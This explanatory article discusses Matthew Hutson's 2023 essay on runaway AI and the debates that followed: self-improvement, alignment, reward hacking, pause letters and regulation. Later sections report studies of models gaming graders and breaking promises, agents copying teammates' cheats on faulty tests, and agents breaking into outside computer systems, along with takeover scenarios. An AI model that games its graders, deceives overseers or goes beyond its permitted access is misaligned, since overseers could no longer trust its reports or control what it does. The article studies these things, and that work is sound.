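# Matthew Hutson's 2023 New Yorker essay "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?"

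## The essay, its author and the spring of 2023

The science writer Matthew Hutson published the essay "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?" in *The New Yorker* on 16 May 2023. In it, he asks whether the singularity is near and whether anyone can prevent it. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human intelligence and people can no longer control it. This account of the essay is based on an interview Hutson gave when it was new and on pages that quote or discuss it.

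In the interview, WhoWhatWhy's podcast *Are We Creating the Species That Will Replace Us?*, Hutson told the journalist Jeff Schechtman that AI might never match people across the board and would perhaps always be worse at some things. But he saw no sign of the work slowing down, and he noted that people now thought a singularity was more possible, and might come sooner, than they had before. He was gloomier about prevention. The technical part is probably easy, he said: "Just stop using computers, but that's not going to happen." So the question in the essay's title is mostly whether enough people would ever agree to stop.

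Schechtman also raised the idea, voiced by some people in the essay, that AI could be the next stage of evolution. Hutson took it seriously, saying that a system that could maintain itself, reproduce and spread would fit many definitions of life. He said it might drive humans extinct, on purpose or as a side effect of its own growth. Humans would then be "in a sense, obsolete", he said, though he wondered whether the word can apply to something that has value in itself.

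### Matthew Hutson

Hutson studied cognitive neuroscience at Brown University and then science writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In his master's thesis, *Artificial intelligence and musical creativity* (Hutson, 2003), he asked whether computers could produce creative works, then or in the future. His main case was Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program by David Cope of the University of California, Santa Cruz, that analyzes a composer's works and produces new pieces in the same style. Hutson asked composers what they thought of the music, examined the program's algorithms, and talked to the experts behind the chess computer Deep Blue. According to his own summary of the thesis, he concluded that computers cannot be creative, because they do not understand the meaning of what they do.

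Twenty years later he still described the technology in modest terms. He told WhoWhatWhy that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word in a text and is trained to produce plausible sentences, with no check on whether they are true or fair. This view is compatible with the essay's concern about machines slipping out of human control. Hutson's example is a household robot that is told to fetch coffee as quickly as possible and runs through a wall or steps on the cat on the way. The robot can do this without understanding meaning, and that lack of understanding is arguably the problem.

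Between the thesis and the essay, he was news editor of *Psychology Today* and wrote *The 7 Laws of Magical Thinking*, a book on the psychology of superstition and religion. ExpertFile's directory profile, *Matthew Hutson*, dates the book to 2012 and gives its subtitle as "How Irrational Beliefs Keep Us Happy, Healthy, and Sane". He is not an obvious person to join a doomsday movement, having written a book about why people believe irrational things.

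He had also been reporting on AI for years. getAbstract's *Matthew Hutson* page includes his *Science* articles on why many consumers distrust self-driving cars (2017), whether AI needs to learn as a child does (2018), and machine-learning software for scientists who cannot code (2019). For *Scientific American*, he has written about bots that get better cooperation from people by deceiving them, and about a superhuman Go-playing system that people could beat with tricks borrowed from a rival program. He is now writing a book on "diverse intelligences" for HarperCollins, according to the *Matthew Hutson* page on The Org, a business directory. He showed some of that interest in the 2023 interview, when he said that ants are smarter than humans in some ways, perhaps at collaborating or following pheromones.

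### What readers had in mind that May

ChatGPT, a chatbot from the company OpenAI, was less than six months old when the essay appeared. It had come out at the end of November 2022. A year later, David Remnick, the editor of *The New Yorker*, recalled that it was "all anybody could think about for a while" as he introduced *Geoffrey Hinton*, a WNYC Studios radio conversation with the computer scientist. When Schechtman interviewed Hutson, Schechtman said that more than 100 million people had signed up for ChatGPT.

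OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on 14 March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and prominent AI scientists signed it.

Then Hinton left Google. He was 75 and had worked for decades on neural networks, computer programs that use simulated neurons to learn from examples. For much of that time few people expected the approach to succeed, but it now underlies nearly all modern AI. On 3 May, Fortune carried an Associated Press report that he had retired to speak more freely. That day he told a conference at MIT that humanity's survival is under threat when "smart things can outsmart us". He had no solution and was not sure one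 existed.

Hinton explained more fully why he had changed his mind in the conversation that WNYC Studios broadcast that autumn. He had once expected machines to need perhaps a hundred years to reach the abilities they already had. He was alarmed by how digital systems share what they learn. Engineers can run 10,000 copies of one neural network, each on different data. When one copy learns something, the others can acquire it by making the same changes to their weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so they rely on talking and writing. Hinton concluded that digital intelligences might already be as good as human ones, and that they could become much smarter and take over. He called this an existential threat, a term for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

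Some in the field were unimpressed. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google. She had in mind above all Google's 2020 ouster of Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models before they became commercial products. In Mitchell's view, Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind ChatGPT), called such fears "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. Hinton had invested in Gomez's company, Cohere.

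Mitchell's complaint in the Fortune report is about priorities, and it could be entirely fair even if Hinton is right about the long run. Gomez, by contrast, disputed the forecast itself.

Governments had also begun to pay attention. Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House on 4 May, and European lawmakers were speeding up talks on new AI rules. Hutson's essay came out on 16 May. On 30 May, Hinton and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

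So Hutson was joining a loud argument. His readers could try GPT-4 and its rivals for themselves, and by his own account those systems could hold up a short conversation but sooner or later lapsed into nonsense. Anyone arguing that a singularity was near had to base the argument on their successors.

### Four terms

Hutson described artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI "as smart as people are in most domains", with the same common sense about the social and physical world and the ability to do most jobs. He doubted that any single test would settle when it had arrived. He told WhoWhatWhy that people decades ago took chess as a measure of general intelligence, but then computers mastered chess and could do nothing else. Another proposed test is the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Hutson thought the language models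 of 2023 could pass a short version, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's top prize with Hinton, believed that they already passed. Each time AI passes a test, Hutson said, someone points to another thing it cannot do. He expected people to accept the AGI label gradually, as more of them came to feel that it fitted.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Hutson linked it to AGI through programming: a system as good as people at most things would be as good at writing software, its own included, and each improvement could speed up the next. The fast version of this story has the nickname "foom", after the sound effect of a comic-book superhero taking off. (The podcast's transcript has "boom".)

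"Singularity" is the most ambiguous of the four words because it combines two claims. Schechtman introduced it as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, while Hutson described it as AI becoming so powerful "that we can't control it". Either could happen without the other. People might keep control of a system smarter than they are, and a much less intelligent one could still do serious damage, as the coffee robot does on a small scale. If surpassing human intelligence automatically meant escaping human control, the only way to prevent the singularity would be to stop building, so any hope of another way to prevent it depends on people being able to control a system smarter than they are.

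The connotations of "singularity" have also changed. In *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?* (2023), a thread about the essay on the discussion site MetaFilter, one reader observed that Hutson presents the singularity as bad from the start, whereas some of those who popularized the idea, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, seemed to look forward to it.

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Hutson's essay describes a "King Midas problem", in which an AI may give you exactly what you asked for but not what you wanted. In the interview, he said that there is no single set of human values, so his first response is always "Whose values?" Even if everyone agreed on one set, he said, nobody could write down what it requires in every situation. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to harm people, but they don't define harm, and doing so would take an endless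 list of rules. Hutson concluded that getting AI to behave in ways everyone can agree are good is "an impossible task".

Hinton meant something narrower by "alignment". He told WNYC Studios that the problem is how to give AI systems goals that lead them to do useful things and never want to take over, and that nobody knows how to do this. By Hutson's standard, a chatbot that makes a discriminatory remark is already misaligned, and perfect alignment is unattainable for the same reason that perfect agreement among people is. A machine could often offend its users and still meet Hinton's standard, provided it never tried to seize control, so Hutson's pessimism about values doesn't show that Hinton's problem is insoluble. Before accepting a claim that alignment "can't be done", it helps to check which meaning the writer has in mind.

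### Voices in the essay

Pages about the essay confirm four of the people whose views Hutson drew on.

In 2023, Stuart Russell was a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, which more than 1,500 universities have used. He had signed the pause letter. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, he has called AI both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s. He is still a professor at Berkeley and is also the founding president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

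Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a major funder of research on AI risk. In early 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and remains a research fellow there. In September 2025 he and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Hutson takes Yudkowsky's lines from his published writing. One compares AI warnings to a fire alarm. Another, which a reader copied into the MetaFilter thread, comes from a March 2023 opinion piece in *Time*, in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

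Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the doubter among the four. When the university publicized the essay that June, it said he believes people worry too much about the singularity, since an AI would not be able "to push a button and destroy the universe". Hanson and Yudkowsky know each other's arguments well, having been the main contributors to the blog *Overcoming Bias* from 2006 to 2009. It has since been Hanson's own blog.

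## How AI might escape control, and why some doubt it

Hutson worries that AI could improve itself until it is far more capable than people, and that such a system might pursue something nobody wanted. The worry depends on both claims, because a superintelligence that did what people intended would be enormously useful, and a program of ordinary ability that pursues the wrong goal usually has a bug that someone can fix.

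### AI that improves AI

Hutson gave WhoWhatWhy two examples of researchers using AI to improve AI. In meta-learning, an algorithm learns how to learn, much as a student given good study advice learns every subject faster. In neural architecture search, AI algorithms look for better AI algorithms. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

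Runaway improvement might not happen. Suppose that AI takes 12 months to double in capability, and that each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. These numbers are invented, and there is no agreed unit of capability, but the example shows how much the pace of improvement depends on k.

| k | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
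| 0.7 | 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 | 39 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 | 26 years |

At k = 0.7, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. Capability would in theory become infinite in month 40, though in practice something would run out first. At k = 1 the pace is steady, and at k = 1.2 it slows. AI could be helping to improve AI in all three rows, so we can't tell from Hutson's examples which row describes the real world.

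*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of this. Let E be the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when the algorithms are already 1 percent better. If E is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even with no extra people or chips. If E is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if E is less than 1, growth tails off. If E stays constant, then k = 2^(1−E), so E is about 1.5 in the k = 0.7 row and about 0.74 in the k = 1.2 row.

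### Does the next step get easier or harder?

The essay quotes an argument for expecting fast progress based on evolution, where the step from chimpanzee to human looks easier than the steps before it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the argument in detail. Evolution took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and then about 1.8 million to get to modern humans. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. Other species should also have nearly caught up, with chimpanzees reaching a crude protolanguage while our ancestors slowly progressed from one to full grammar. Chimpanzees didn't reach it, and the human brain still looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain.

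One objection is that natural selection may have favored better brains more strongly in the last step, once our ancestors competed mainly with their brains. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks the arithmetic of selection limits how much it can explain. A new mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading to the whole population, and it needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has a 2 percent chance of spreading and needs about 2,300 generations, while one with a 0.1 percent advantage has a 0.2 percent chance and needs about 23,000. So if improvements to the brain had brought ever smaller benefits, brain evolution would have almost stalled.

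Yudkowsky adds that an AI could use its advances to make its own brain bigger or faster, which humans could never do with their inventions, such as farming, science and computers.

I think the weak point is the move from evolution to engineering.

Yudkowsky himself says that increasing intelligence may be hard for engineers even if it was easy for natural selection. The fossils also cover only the rise to human intelligence, while the argument depends on what happens beyond it.

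In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University grants that AI may approach human intelligence. But he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect growth to keep accelerating until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He stresses that this is a strong claim. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousandfold gain just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. Extrapolating a curve like this has gone wrong before. In a famous 1960 model, world population became infinite in 2026.

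Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a regular pace from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so the industry needed far more money and people to maintain that pace.

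The chip example can support either side, because it shows both that ideas got harder to find and that enough extra researchers can make up for it. If AI systems can do the research, a lab can add researchers by running more copies. Cunningham and colleagues add the two effects together. Existing progress makes further progress harder, which on its own keeps E below 1, but it also produces more capable AI researchers, which raises E. Thorstad's historical data are mainly about the first effect, so they don't show how large the second will be.

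In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author instead defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying for safety and much better supported. The invented example shows why this could matter, since at k = 1 capability grows a thousandfold in ten years without an explosion.

### Measuring the loop

Researchers have begun to estimate the strength of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. By that rough estimate, the loop is too weak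 to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

Their estimate leaves out research taste, the judgment of which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste in 20 models and 24 human experts, using eight open-ended AI research problems. The models and experts described an experiment, a separate AI coding agent ran it and reported the results, and they then planned the next one, without writing any code themselves. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, or 120 hours in all.

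Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each problem (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and it cost about a thirtieth of what the experts cost on average. The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

That sounds like the k = 0.7 row, but it is a single jump between two steady rates. The quality of the models' final results shows no jump at all, having doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So the models are getting much quicker at reaching a good answer, while the answers themselves improve at the old pace. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 submitted solutions for originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. (The human experts' solutions had none either.)

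Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI ran every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range of assumptions. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of a key parameter's range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Whether progress sustains itself therefore depends largely on whether labs can remove humans from the process entirely.

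One obstacle is choosing which problems to work on, a skill TasteVal doesn't test. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the research that human communities pursued, and the AI agents fall well short. But this test measures agreement with human researchers, so it could miss a good idea that no human had.

### Getting exactly what you asked for

Greater capability is dangerous only if it serves the wrong end. Four cases from Hutson's essay and interview show how that could happen.

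| Case | What people wanted | What counted as success | What resulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Midas (myth) | Wealth | Everything he touched turned to gold | His food turned to gold too |
| Paper clips (thought experiment) | Paper clips to sell | As many paper clips as possible | The machine takes people apart for their atoms |
| Boat race (real program) | A boat that wins the race | Points in the game | The program collected points instead of finishing |
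| Dog treats (Hutson's analogy) | Good work | A reward from whoever grades the work | The system cheats or deceives to get the reward |

Hutson told WhoWhatWhy that the paper-clip machine is trying to be helpful, and that more intelligence makes things worse because it makes the machine better at finding loopholes. The boat program is a harmless example of the same gap between goal and score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task.

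The paper-clip story looks dated in one respect, because today's language models usually interpret requests as people intend them. The dog-treat problem remains. A system that correctly identifies what its users want can still pursue the reward instead, and if the grader is easy to fool, the system can get the reward by fooling it.

### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson expects AI to transform the world. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he says an economy dominated by AI might double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. But he thinks "foom", a sudden explosion in which one AI overtakes everybody else, is far-fetched.

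For that to happen, Hanson argues, a small venture would have to stumble on one extraordinarily powerful innovation and keep others from using it. Even farming and industry, two of the biggest innovations in history, benefited large parts of the world together. The venture's system would also have to be far smarter than people in nearly every important area and good at coordinating its own enormous operations. It would have to be an agent with its own plans rather than a tool. Finally, its goals would have to match its owners' wishes in testing and then diverge drastically, without anyone noticing in time. Hanson put the overall probability at much less than one percent.

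In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he also argues that because companies are harmed by their AI systems' mistakes, they have good reason to test the systems in unusual situations and to watch for deception. He expects the worst failures to resemble a military coup or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad for those involved but seldom threaten the rest of the world.

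In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky replies to the idea that one project could never outpace everyone else. He notes that most people aren't scientists, and those who are spend years in school, sleep every night and share ideas through slow speech. He suspects that humanity applies little enough thinking to a given scientific problem that a well-funded AI project could match it.

A better reply to Hanson, though, works even without foom. His case depends heavily on testing, which helps only if a system behaves in tests as it will elsewhere. If it doesn't, the same hidden fault could spread through many companies' systems during a gradual takeoff, and the extra time would help less than Hanson expects.

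### What tests can miss

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that pursues a high score will behave identically to one that pursues what its developers intend whenever the score rewards what they intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

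They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's rates were 40 and 24 percent. More training had made the model more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. The released o3 got safety training, so these rates don't apply to it. But the results show that ordinary training for capability can produce the dog-treat problem, and that a model's honesty in a test may depend on its belief that honesty scores well.

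Testing one system at a time can also miss cheating that spreads between systems. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

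An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than the reviewer's rejections. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

Some of these results also support Hanson's view. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. In the largest experiment, with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbors on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Jaffe and Sherburn, who designed their tasks and prompts to discourage cheating, found none in the final submissions of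 the leading models. Careful design evidently helps, as Hanson would predict. But a company that tested Vaid's agents only one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in a team.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, treats these incidents as a loss of control and a reason for aggressive regulation. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the most serious case, as saying it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". So far the damage has stayed within the limits Hanson had in mind, but the companies' monitoring failed to prevent it.

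Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, think "rogue" is the wrong word. They argue that a language model extends a plot already set up by its instructions and surroundings, and cannot judge whether the plot still makes sense. A truly general intelligence would do so, they argue, so the incidents show the limits of AI's generality. They agree that the systems pose risks. They may well be right about the agents' inner workings, but that offers little comfort, because the paper-clip machine also carries out a plan without questioning it. And understanding a conflict doesn't guarantee a good choice. The late version of o3 often stated in its reasoning that it was choosing between its promise and the grader's reward, and then broke the promise.

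## Whether AI development could be paused or regulated

Hutson told WhoWhatWhy that preventing the singularity is technically easy but "a very difficult social problem". He listed people's reasons for continuing to develop AI. Companies could make trillions of dollars from AI that trades in the markets or invents new medicines. Countries don't want to fall behind one another. Researchers are curious, and new results bring them grants, tenure and the respect of colleagues. AI is also useful in health care, science and entertainment, so few people want to shut it all down.

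The benefits of AI are a reason not to pause at all, while profit and national security are mainly reasons not to pause alone, because a company or country loses more by stopping if its rivals continue. Hutson called this the coordination problem, meaning that no country will pause if it knows that others might carry on and dominate the world with their AI.

### Two labs and a penalty

Suppose two labs each choose between pausing and racing. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that lab.

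| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each if both had paused.

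Suppose someone enforces a penalty of 2 for racing. Racing is then worth 2 to A if B pauses and −1 if B races, while pausing is still worth 3 and 0. Pausing is now the better choice for A in both cases.

Any penalty above 1 would deter cheating here if cheats were certain to receive it, but the penalty must be larger when inspectors miss some of them. If inspectors catch only 40 percent of cheats, a penalty of 2 averages 0.8 per cheat, which is too low to deter racing. A penalty of 10 would work even if inspectors caught only one cheat in nine.

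The example also assumes that winning the race is good for the winner. A lab that expected the first superintelligence to kill everyone would replace the 4 and both 1s with 0, so it would have nothing to gain by racing, with or without a penalty. Much of the disagreement over whether labs can coordinate is about how dangerous they think the technology is.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) proposed a six-month pause that would be "public and verifiable" and include all the key actors. If the labs didn't act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. These terms reflected the coordination problem, but the letter didn't specify who would inspect the labs or what the penalty would be for violations.

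Labs and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that labs followed them. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. It quoted OpenAI's earlier statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and said that point had come.

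The letter cited the precedents of human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. These cases show that scientists can hold back from risky research, but no company stood to make trillions of dollars from human cloning, as some might from A.I.

The institute counts 31,810 signatures on the letter. For *Why They're Worried*, MIT researchers Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Most respondents did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about.

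Signatories of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development wanted attention from developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would let ethicists get in their way.

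The sample is small, and signatories willing to discuss the letter may differ from those who weren't, so it can't show how common each motive was among the tens of thousands who signed. But it is a good reason not to assume that every signatory supported a six-month pause.

No pause followed, and OpenAI later released GPT-5 and GPT-6. Reiner believed in 2023 that companies had slowed down a little, though he admitted that nobody could know. The letter was much more successful at attracting attention, and Struckman and Kupiec describe the public reaction as "explosive".

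In its September 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

### Yudkowsky's moratorium

In "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough", which TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page dates to 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky argued that the pause letter asked for far too little. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from a proposal to its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He added that researchers would have to succeed on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

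He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the big clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He insisted that the United States not use the plan to gain an advantage over China.

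Hutson's essay quotes Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes, which is part of his plan for an international ban and concerns a country outside the agreement that is building a GPU cluster. On its own, the quotation sounds like a call for bombing rather than a way to enforce the ban. According to a passage that a reader copied into the MetaFilter thread *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?*, Hutson added that Yudkowsky would carry out such an airstrike even at the risk of "a full nuclear exchange". In the *Time* article, those words come from a separate sentence, which ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war. Hutson's summary is still fair, because Yudkowsky also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk from large training runs. Yudkowsky later clarified on Twitter that he had not meant the first use of nuclear weapons.

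In the two-lab example, an airstrike is a very large penalty, but it works only if the other side believes the threat. Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a full-scale war, but Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb data centers in a nuclear-armed state would be much harder to believe and much more dangerous to carry out.

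Whether the plan is reasonable depends mostly on how likely disaster is without it. Yudkowsky is close to certain that everyone will die if AI development continues, and on that assumption even a serious risk of war is worth taking. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent has to weigh it against the added chance of nuclear war, and could well support the moratorium but reject the airstrikes.

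A later paper from Yudkowsky's institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a halt to dangerous advances that would leave people free to use today's safe applications. The researchers accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that a halt would be costly for industry and financial markets, but they think racing to superintelligence would be worse.

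### Thousands of labs, or a few?

One reader in the MetaFilter thread thought any ban was hopeless because there were too many places to inspect, and quoted the essay's phrase "thousands of labs around the world, run by universities, corporations, and governments". Another replied that this might confuse research with engineering, which governments can regulate differently.

Thousands of labs study AI, but very few can train a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) stressed that the letter's request concerned "a very small pool" and not AI research in general. Even fewer companies supply the key hardware. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier training, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines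 that print their finest patterns. This concentration may not last, because China is trying to build its own supply chain. For now, inspectors would have a few companies to watch, along with some very large data centers that use a lot of electricity.

Hutson also told WhoWhatWhy that even with international treaties, someone in a bedroom could still create a self-improving AI that escapes. A good gaming graphics card can do roughly 10^14 calculations a second. At that speed, it would take about 3,200 years to do the 10^25 training calculations above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It would take 32,000 years to reach 10^26, where California's law for frontier models starts. If training became a thousand times more efficient, the equivalent of the larger job would still take 32 years.

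However, a person at home doesn't have to start from nothing. Companies have released many open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A pause in training wouldn't undo those releases. Useful research can also be done on a small scale. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research taste, each experiment ran on a single high-end chip. Someone at home might well discover a better training method, but would need a data center to turn it into a frontier system.

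The bedroom remark is wrong about frontier training today but more plausible about misuse, which Hutson also mentioned. It could become less wrong about training over time, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Yudkowsky wanted a cap on computing power that falls over time for this reason, since a fixed cap would allow increasingly dangerous systems.

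### The law so far

No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a general pause in AI development. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

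California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

These laws mainly help outsiders see what the labs are doing. In the two-lab example, they improve inspections but don't penalize racing, since a company can obey all of them and still train the most powerful model it can afford. California's maximum fine would also be trivial for a company that expected to earn billions by being first.

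In the US Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Anthropic had meanwhile been showing lawmakers its own confidential draft bill, which Politico published that October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, writes that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

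Under the bill, independent evaluators would check the labs' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The labs could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. It would set no standards for evaluators and require no license. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This is another coordination problem, because an evaluator that insists on thorough tests loses customers to less demanding competitors.

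The word "imminent" may be the bigger difficulty. A court would want evidence of a specific danger, and a model that behaves well in tests provides none. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 suggest that good behavior in a test can depend on what the model predicts the grader will reward. By the time the danger was obvious enough to convince a judge, the model could already be in wide use or have escaped. But the requirement protects companies from officials who block models on a hunch, and a weaker standard of proof would remove that protection.

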